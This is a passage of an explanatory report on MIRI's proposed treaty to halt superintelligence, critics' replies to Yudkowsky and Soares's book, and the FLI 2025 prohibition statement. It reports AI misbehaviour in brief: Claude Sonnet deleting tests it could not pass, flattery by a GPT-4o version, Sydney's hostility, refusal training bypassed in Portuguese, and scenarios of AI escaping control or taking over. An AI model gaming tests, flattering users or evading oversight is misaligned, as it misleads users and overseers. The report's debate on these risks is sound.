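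At declared data centres, inspectors could check operators' declarations by using tamper-proof cameras, measuring power consumption and rerunning some of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training a model needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. To find undeclared sites, the coalition would rely on national intelligence services and whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum.

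A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision to inspect it. But the council decides by consensus, so the US and China, the two countries best able to run a secret project, could each veto an inspection on their own soil. Each could still monitor the other with its own spies and satellites, which the treaty would forbid the other to obstruct.

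In 2026 MIRI published several follow-up projects on verification, covering whether developers could secretly spread a training run across many sites during a halt, how limits on chip-to-chip traffic might work, and how information could leak out of a monitored data centre. Another covered the use of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas within a chip, to monitor the chip's use without exposing private data. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away, and until it arrives the agreement would need people on site.

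### What would happen to violators

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, due within five days. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to act proportionately and say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would agree not to treat the action as aggression, and the council would review it.

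These provisions set a procedure for the airstrikes that Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME. Many treaties leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues preferred to spell them out because they think clear consequences deter better. They do not want countries to rely on force alone, however. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had rejected a world in which rival states restrain each other only through sabotage and threats (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025).

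Any member could leave with a year's notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

### How the halt could end

The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A cautious project under global monitoring could then build superintelligence.

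These conditions appear in the discussion, not in the treaty text, which provides for a review conference every three years and lets the council amend the agreement by consensus. In practice, the US and China would have to agree that it was safe to resume development, using whatever evidence they found convincing. So the proposal is still an open-ended halt, now with some suggested conditions. The halt also might not last as long as MIRI wants. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders could have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

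### Objections

Critics often say that countries outside the agreement would carry on and overtake the ones that stopped. MIRI replies that the agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. This is a good answer for most countries, which cannot make such chips, but a weaker one for a nuclear-armed state that refuses to join and can obtain enough chips on the black market. (Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.) A state outside the agreement would also not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate against a strike on a data centre.

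The history of the NPT is not reassuring either. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and kept building them despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite these cases, and they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their halt could not allow even one such failure. In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would also kill the people who built it. This difference helps his case, but it will restrain a government only if its leaders believe him.

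Another objection is that the draft would let a committee of government representatives decide which research to ban. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a halt cannot work without it and that the ban could be narrow. Researchers could ask the committee what is allowed, but they could not appeal its answer because only governments can use the dispute procedure. The nuclear precedent is also legally uncertain, since the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether secrecy by default violates free speech.

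The line between permitted and prohibited research would also be hard to draw. Much alignment research develops new ways to train general-purpose models, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations but does not settle whether such methods would be permitted. This is a serious gap because the halt is meant to give alignment researchers time to succeed.

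The third problem is that better algorithms make fixed thresholds go out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s that now needs two years to train a model at the upper limit would, a year from now, need only eight months to train an equally capable one, and a year after that, under three months. They reply that the research ban would slow this progress and that the technical body could lower the thresholds if it didn't.

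A month after the draft came out, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model might fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, the same cluster would need only 12 days after one year. So the reply depends heavily on the research ban, which is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. A few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute. A single invention can also make a large difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress. If the ban failed, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

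Training limits also miss improvements from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a MIRI fellowship project examined in August 2026. Scher and colleagues (2026) republished their paper in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026. They still believed the proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and repeated their warning that advances in AI could make it less effective.

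### Would governments agree to it?

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, last updated in October) collects statements that suggest China might cooperate. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", including monitoring and emergency response systems. In September China's main AI standards body warned of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

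None of the government statements in the memo calls for a halt. The closest is from 2023, when China's ambassador to the UN wanted to ensure that humanity could "press the stop button at critical moments". That resembles the off switch MIRI wants as a fallback. The full agreement would require much more of China, which would have to admit American inspectors to its data centres and might have to stop improving its chip industry while it still trails Taiwan's. The US would give up its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks.

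MIRI has drafted smaller steps but shows little enthusiasm for them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the proposal on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises in a footnote against measures that only preserve the option of a later shutdown, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". The November paper describes a gradual route in which the US and China would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs, and test their verification methods before adopting the full agreement. Scher and colleagues call this scenario hypothetical, not a recommendation, but they list steps governments could start now, such as tracking chips.

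Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky explicitly back the team's policy work, having endorsed Scher's autumn 2026 statement on MIRI's behalf. In another memo, MIRI warned against assuming that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue AI agent, because agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. If MIRI is right, governments would have to complete any gradual route before such agents exist, since controls on chips and training would do much less against an AI that had already escaped.

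## How did other alignment researchers respond to MIRI's change of course?

Most people who publicly argued with MIRI about its new strategy already believed that AI could kill everyone, but they disagreed with MIRI about how likely that was and what to do about it. Some of the earliest responses were comments on Bourgon's January 2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

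One commenter admired the humility it must have taken for one of the original alignment organisations to put policy ahead of research, and guessed that the decision had been painful for people who had devoted their lives to a technical solution. Another had hoped for the change for some time but thought it would be difficult in practice, because MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and politics takes different skills. A third asked how confident MIRI was that a research institute could make any difference in policy.

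One reader asked why MIRI, which needed to convince officials, was publishing on web forums rather than in journals or newspapers. A defender replied that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than the media, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. But another reader pointed out that MIRI had held its views for decades, so it had had plenty of time to publish in journals.

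One commenter predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in dissuading people from technical research. As evidence, the commenter pointed to the thread, which was full of agreement from people who probably had no political power but might have helped solve alignment. Another reader accepted MIRI's premises but asked why Soares and Yudkowsky, if they want smarter humans to do the alignment work, wouldn't put the extra effort into brain emulation instead of a treaty. Someone replied that emulation is many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI is probably only a few years away.

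These were quick reactions. The prediction about influence now looks somewhat too pessimistic, given the attention MIRI has since received in Congress. The worry about technical work came up again in the argument over the book.

### Does the case depend on a fast takeoff?

Takeoff speed is how fast AI would go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. If takeoff is slow, researchers will have years to study AIs about as capable as people and use them to work on alignment.

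*The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, claimed that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. MIRI's critics argued about this with MIRI staff in the comments in August 2025. They included Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control, and some of his coworkers. The critics said the claim was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Go, MIRI's own example, fits the claim only if you start counting from when programs could already beat a top professional.

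A MIRI researcher conceded that the passage was hyperbole. He suggested writing instead that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, humans usually can't keep up within a few years. The critics replied that this would complicate the argument a lot, because superintelligence would then arrive in a world that had already had human-level AI for several years. One of them thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

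MIRI's side asked whether the window changed what anyone should do, and suspected the critics were too sure what it would look like. One critic replied that someone who expects an invasion of the United States, but doesn't know on which coast, may want a bigger army either way. They still shouldn't call it an invasion of the East Coast, because that makes the forecast harder for others to assess.

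Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff doesn't remove the main difficulty. However gradually AI advances, developers can learn only from systems too weak to destroy them, and what they learn has to work the first time on a system that can. Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains. But he thought Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that the lessons would *probably* fail to carry over, since things often keep working in new conditions, as a machine built in America usually does in Australia.

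Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical case in which two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Researchers notice twelve of them early, in weaker systems, and anticipate another six, but nobody foresees the remaining six. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows how a careful effort could fail but not that it probably would. Shlegeris himself recognised that the comparison with a machine also has a weakness, because an AI working against its developers may reveal a problem only when it is able to win.

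Yudkowsky and Soares's book took the argument to a larger audience. Clara Collier reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025). She wrote that their argument depends on a fast takeoff, which they barely defend. In her view, their claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence follows only if present AIs are so different from it that studying them teaches us nothing. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it had spent plenty of time in between.

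Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that the book's disaster story deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until humanity has lost control. On the claim that humanity gets only one shot, he compared superintelligence to a killer asteroid found too late for a second attempt at stopping it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still have to succeed the first time. On this view, present alignment work is relevant but insufficient.

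Collier conceded in the comments on Harms's essay that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme. She still thought the story depended on a sudden jump, because its AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours overnight and produces a workable escape plan. Another commenter checked the text and found that Sable had had these thoughts before, and that three engineering advances had made it able to act on them. The commenter argued that OpenAI had made a similar leap with its first reasoning model.

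The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, had made a related objection on X. He thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align each new generation. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger wrote that a slow takeoff is better only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one, and he doubted that anyone should count on a slow takeoff. Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the idea of a gradual takeoff, gave a fast one a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he went on to lose.

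Shlegeris identified the gap in MIRI's case most precisely in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. To support the broader claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares must also argue either that the world will still look like this when superintelligence arrives or that the changes before then will not matter. Shlegeris thinks they believe the second but barely defend it.

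In his defence, Bensinger said he expects humans and weaker AIs to make basically no progress on alignment in a race, because the work requires a new understanding of intelligence. He argued that an AI not smart enough to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably not smart enough to do that work either. But he presents this as a guess. He and Harms therefore show that a slow takeoff could still end in catastrophe, but not that years of practice with capable AI assistants would barely change the odds.

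### Is near-certainty of doom justified?

The critics also thought the risk was serious. MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover high, "e.g. 1%-40%", though he had elsewhere given a range of 1% to 10%. One commenter on Liron Shapira's *Statement of Support for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a post inviting LessWrong users to endorse the book, put the chance of a takeover at 45% and the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction at 30%. Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, but she objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to prove something much stronger.

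The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave the most explicit calculation, which Harms examined in a long reply. It has five stages, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

| What might save humanity | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
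| People catch dangerous AI in the act and ban it | 60% |
| The AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers even that an insane risk.

Harms thinks the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is itself at fault, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to give every stage a middling probability, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. They also underestimate how much one failure should raise their expectation of the next, and they forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Harms showed that the same method can also make catastrophe look likely. Assuming a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years gives a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

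He is right that the stages are closely linked. If ordinary training and every better method have failed, the developers are probably not very good at spotting dangerous behaviour either. Allowing for this would raise the 2.6%, perhaps by a lot, but not to near certainty without further argument.

Bensinger came close to using the same reasoning against MacAskill. He listed the assumptions he thought MacAskill needed for things to go well and wrote that it was hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together. He insisted that he was not just multiplying probabilities, but each side can describe the other's view as a long chain of doubtful steps.

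Harms also conceded that a non-expert who reads the book and comes away as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making an error, since no single book on a wild and controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident. In his view, the book argues that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, but does not argue for how sure readers should be of this. Yudkowsky and Soares's own confidence comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none.

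This answers the charge that they are irrational, but it means critics are mostly right that the book does not justify its certainty. Readers cannot check those years of failed attempts. Other researchers have also spent years on the problem and are less pessimistic.

### What do present models show?

Collier accused Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence from present AI only when it suited them. They argue that AIs will have strange, alien goals because developers grow them rather than craft them, but Yudkowsky had drawn the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AI by hand. Collier thought that training on human writing might count against the argument, because it gives models human values and ways of thinking. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist. By the time of her review, ChatGPT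 had 700 million weekly users and open hostility of that kind was extremely rare.

MacAskill likewise called current models imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned at all, and that models look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage when they go wrong. He cited Sydney, xAI's Grok and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. He also doubts that human approval is the right thing to train on, because an AI trained on slaveholders' ratings of its answers would have learned to defend slavery.

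Bensinger is also suspicious of developers' fixes. After developers trained models to refuse dangerous requests in English, users got round the training by asking in Portuguese. He takes such cases as a sign that companies patch symptoms without understanding their causes. During the argument over *The Problem*, Yudkowsky said much the same about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was deleting software tests it could not pass instead of fixing the code.

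Shlegeris did not think that example settled what would happen if developers went slowly. If they found methods that stopped this kind of cheating and kept working until AI could replace AI researchers, he thought those methods would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. Developers could partly test this prediction through experience, but they could not test whether the methods would work on an AI capable of taking over until someone had built one.

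MIRI has a good reason to treat bad behaviour as more informative than good behaviour. An AI that could not win a rebellion has little to gain from attempting one, so its obedience is weak evidence that it is safe. But Collier is right that, by this reasoning, almost no good news could weaken MIRI's argument, since even a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence until an AI could win. Bensinger similarly asked the optimists what result would convince them that their approach was failing, and whether it would come early enough for governments to react. Neither side gave a clear threshold.

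### Should someone who puts the risk at 10% support a halt?

Bensinger thought even a modest estimate of the risk should be enough to cause alarm. If a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, he wrote, you would stop your family from boarding it. If it were the only plane out of a war zone, you would at least be loud about how desperate the situation was.

MacAskill replied that he knew nobody who both put the risk at 10% and thought a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it. He favours what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down once it begins to speed up its own development. He expects that stage to matter much more than when it begins. He even leans towards thinking faster progress now would be mildly good, because society would wake up to AI earlier and a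 shortage of chips would hold back the later acceleration.

In his original review, he had called a ban extremely unlikely and warned that a badly implemented one could leave more competitors in the race when it resumed. Another commenter asked how a set of small measures was supposed to delay AI by decades or make it safe, and why those measures could not include proposing a plan that would actually work.

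The plane comparison works if staying on the ground is possible and safe. MacAskill objects that a campaign for a halt may not achieve one. Suppose the risk is 10% and the campaign has a 1% chance of removing it. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while technical work that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% does ten times as much good. If the risk is 95% and technical work is nearly hopeless, the campaign is the better choice. These figures are illustrative, but they show why MIRI's confidence matters to its strategy and why agreeing that the risk is 10% does not settle whether to campaign for a halt.

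People can want a halt without putting much effort into it, though, and Bensinger asked for little more than that. He thought people like MacAskill would lose little by saying publicly that the race is insane and that it would be better to coordinate and stop. MacAskill's experience suggests that the downside may be larger. He had tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety to start giving. He failed because the potential donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill suspected that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a large part of the reason. This is the kind of harm the commenter had predicted in 2024, but it is a single anecdote, and the article came out before MIRI announced its new strategy.

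A low risk estimate may also assume that people will stop. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6% included a 60% chance that humanity would catch and ban dangerous AI if alignment failed. Without that chance, the estimate rises to about 6.5%. Harms objected to citing a low risk as grounds for calm when it is low partly because the world might impose a ban. Anyone who relies on a ban after a near miss has some reason to help prepare for that ban now.

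### Who accepted the policy?

Of the reviewers, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted MIRI's policy most fully, though he was less certain than MIRI. In his *Book Review* (2025), he added "probably" before "dies" in the book's thesis and otherwise agreed with it. The next month he announced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that he had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. He wants building superintelligence to be prohibited until the risk is very low, though not necessarily zero.

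Shlegeris rejected both the near-certainty and the halt. He recommended the book to general readers as the best available introduction to the danger, but suggested skipping the last part, and he expects more from incremental measures than from a ban. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, though, he said the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. MacAskill takes a similar position. Bensinger had accused him of opposing government monitoring of computing power and of wanting to race ahead, and MacAskill denied both. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident in his reading, but complained that nobody could have guessed from the review how much they agreed on. Shlegeris and MacAskill both support something close to tools for pacing AI development.

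The forecaster Peter Wildeford also found the book's claims overconfident and warned about the costs of shutting down AI development, as Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Collier was the most hostile to the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, half the limit in MIRI's later draft treaty. She wrote that mainstream safety organisations regard such policies as impossible to implement and ruinous for the global economy. Harms replied that hardly anyone keeps such chips at home and that existing AI would stay available. He accepted that the world would lose whatever income the next models might have generated, but argued that this would fall far short of economic ruin. Collier's deeper objection was that the chip limits make sense only to someone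 who already believes that a single AI will escape all monitoring and no other system will be able to counter it.

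## Which researchers signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and what did they agree to?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The statement made a milder demand than the book, and a much larger group signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The signatories turned out to disagree about what the statement means.

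### What would the statement prohibit?

The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place at least until two conditions hold. One is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The other is what they call "strong public buy-in". Above this call, the Future of Life Institute printed a paragraph of context that describes superintelligence and lists fears about it, from people losing their economic role to human extinction.

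The word "prohibition" suggests a law, but the sentence doesn't mention a government, treaty or penalty, so either a national law or a worldwide agreement would fit the wording. Mary-Anne Williams, an academic who signed after more than thirty years in AI, nevertheless described the statement in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Most signatories may want that, since a ban in one country would leave the others free to carry on, but the statement doesn't specify it.

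Because the statement calls for prohibiting "development", a lab that built a superintelligence would break the rule even if it used the system only internally. When development begins is less clear. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reads the sentence as saying, roughly, that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. On that reading, companies could keep building ordinary AI, but a regulator would have to estimate the chance for each large training run before anyone had seen what the model could do.

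FLI's paragraph of context defines superintelligence as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so an AI that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but negotiated badly would not count. Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory who runs the research group Palisade, stressed that the definition also covers persuasion, hacking and politics.

FLI's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lowered the bar to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. An AI might pass that test well before it passed the stricter one. (The release dates from the launch, although FLI's website now puts it in March 2026.) In the press, Fortune (2025) wrote of outperforming "the entirety of humanity", which could mean all people working together. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua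 Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) said that the signatories wanted to suspend work on AGI, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

### When could the prohibition end?

The signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" both conditions hold. They don't call for lifting it once the conditions are met, so people who never want superintelligence could sign alongside people who hope to build it safely.

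"Broad scientific consensus" requires less than proof or unanimity, but FLI did not say which scientists would have to agree. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that would profit if the ban ended.

The scientists would also have to agree that development *will* be safe, not only that it can be. Someone who knew of a safe method but expected a hurried company to skip it could not join the consensus. FLI later endorsed a weaker version in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of demands that it backed alongside trade unions, religious groups and other campaigners. The declaration's clause on superintelligence, which also appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, is nearly identical but uses the words "can be done". Both versions separately require that development be done "controllably", so even a superintelligence that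 treated everyone well would fail if nobody could overrule it.

FLI had some evidence on the public condition from a poll of 2,000 American adults, which it published two days before the statement. According to SiliconANGLE, 64% wanted superhuman AI either banned or suspended until someone proves it safe. An overlapping 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% favoured the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, presumably including people with no opinion.

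A poll like this could measure buy-in, but FLI did not say how much support is strong enough, or whether "public" means Americans or people worldwide. It also did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. In practice, the governments that imposed the prohibition would probably decide when to lift it.

### How many people signed?

The statement came out with more than 800 signatures, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, which cited the Financial Times. The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 later that day, and by early evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advertising over 15,000. The total had reached 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety then reported more than 50,000. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the figure at almost 65,000 at the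 end of October, despite its title.

Later signature counts conflict. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, reported more than 120,000 signatures. By February 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015, and it showed the same number in June. But in July the statement's own website gave 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

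The Ekō signatures may explain part of the gap. On launch day, a user who shared the Future of Life Institute's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Ekō checked names less strictly and that its signatures were included in the total. The institute may have later removed many of them from one counter but not the other, though this is a guess. The lower figure is safer to cite. Neither figure is strong evidence of expert opinion, because anyone could sign.

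### Which AI researchers signed?

Hinton and Bengio gave the statement most of its scientific credibility. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and works on safety at Berkeley, was the best-known academic safety researcher on the list. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that many contributors to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded that year to build guardrails for AI agents, also signed. So did members of Mila, including its president, Valérie Pisano.

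Yao was one of two senior Chinese scientists who signed. The other was Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zhang had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. In September 2024, Yao had joined Hinton and Bengio in urging governments to act on AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that the proposals in that appeal included funds for independent research on technical checks. A prohibition goes much further. These signatures show that the idea has respectable supporters in China, but they are little evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

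Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, was a more surprising signatory. In a Future of Life Institute assessment published in December 2025, reviewers described Z.ai and its competitors as all racing towards AGI or superintelligence, and mentioned that Zhang had just signed a call to ban superintelligence. His signature did not commit Z.ai to anything. He could consistently sign and keep competing if he wants a rule that binds everyone and intends to compete until it exists.

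Few people at the leading labs signed. SiliconANGLE found two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on the list at launch. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reported six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, without naming them. None were in the companies' leadership. It reported no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, although the institute's October newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta. The newsletter may have included people who had already left.

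Fifteen people is a tiny share of the staff of three large companies. Anthropic alone employs far more than six safety researchers, so most of the people who work on safety inside the labs did not sign. Their not signing is weak evidence of what they think, because some may have disagreed with the text and others may not have wanted to ask publicly for a ban on their employer's main goal.

The table compares some of the best-known signatories with people who signed only the earlier texts. Fortune noted at the time that Altman, Hassabis and Hinton had signed the extinction statement but not the earlier pause letter.

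| Name | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio (Mila, LawZero) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zvi Mowshowitz (writer on AI) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steve Wozniak (Apple co-founder) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Yes | No | No |
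| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | No | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No | Yes | No |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | No | Yes | No |

Among the scientists, Hinton moved the furthest. Before signing the 2025 call, he had endorsed a 2024 letter in which current and former lab employees asked the companies to be more open about risks. Bengio and Russell signed both texts, as well as an earlier letter asking for a six-month pause. Their position also changed, since the 2025 call asks for a prohibition with no fixed end date.

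Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed. He was glad at the time that it existed, but now calls that gladness a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed, and that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023.

### How did the signatories explain themselves?

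Russell gave the mildest explanation. He said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, pointed out that developers themselves say the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and asked whether adequate safety measures were "too much to ask". On his reading, governments would treat superintelligence roughly like a new medicine, which a company may not sell until it has shown that it is safe.

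That fits the first condition well but the second less well, because regulators do not normally need strong public buy-in before they approve a medicine. Tegmark, whose institute organised the statement, said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". Williams wrote that she and the others had called for research on superintelligence to stop, which is broader still. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people expect scientists to meet the conditions. Those who expect it to happen before long can reasonably call this a safety requirement, while those who expect it never to happen see a ban.

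In a comment added to his signature, Bengio wrote that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Before anyone builds superintelligence, he wrote, scientists must find a way to make AI "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through its own misaligned behaviour or through malicious use, and the public must have more influence over the decision. These requirements closely match the statement's two conditions. He presented the first as necessary "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems open to building it one day.

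Other signatories do not want superintelligence at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". The actor Stephen Fry said that it would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, the first condition could never be met, because scientists could not truthfully agree that superintelligence was controllable. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought that companies use the word for AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", a meaning that has little to do with FLI's definition.

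People closer to the field mostly cited competition and poor understanding of AI as their reasons. Ladish wrote that developing superintelligence under intense competitive pressure, with anything like today's understanding, would be insane. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the statement "basically common sense" and acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy proposal. He also remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company had to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let the company build it. The statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, would give the public that power to block development.

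Soares also signed, though he would have written a different text. According to Mowshowitz, he wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". The differences are not that small, since MIRI wants limits on training now and the October statement includes none. But an organisation that wants more may lose little by supporting a weaker demand in the same direction, unless politicians treat it as enough.

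### Who did not sign?

Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed the most conspicuous people who did not sign, including Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who runs Microsoft's AI division, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. FLI still quoted earlier warnings about AI from Altman and Musk on the statement's website, The Daily Beast reported.

In 2023, Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". His complaint applies more strongly to FLI's 2025 statement, because the pause letter named GPT-4 as its threshold, while the new statement only described abilities that no system had.

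In July 2026, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees' request for pacing tools. Fortune (2026) reported that several of Anthropic's other co-founders also signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Senior people at all four labs have therefore publicly supported preparing for a slowdown, but none of the labs' leaders had signed the prohibition when FLI checked.

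Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award. He did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted. Around the time of the new statement, he was arguing that large language models are overrated and heading for a technological dead end, according to The Decoder. Someone who thinks the present approach will never reach superintelligence has little reason to prohibit it. LeCun also called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it.

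### Is the term too vague to prohibit anything?

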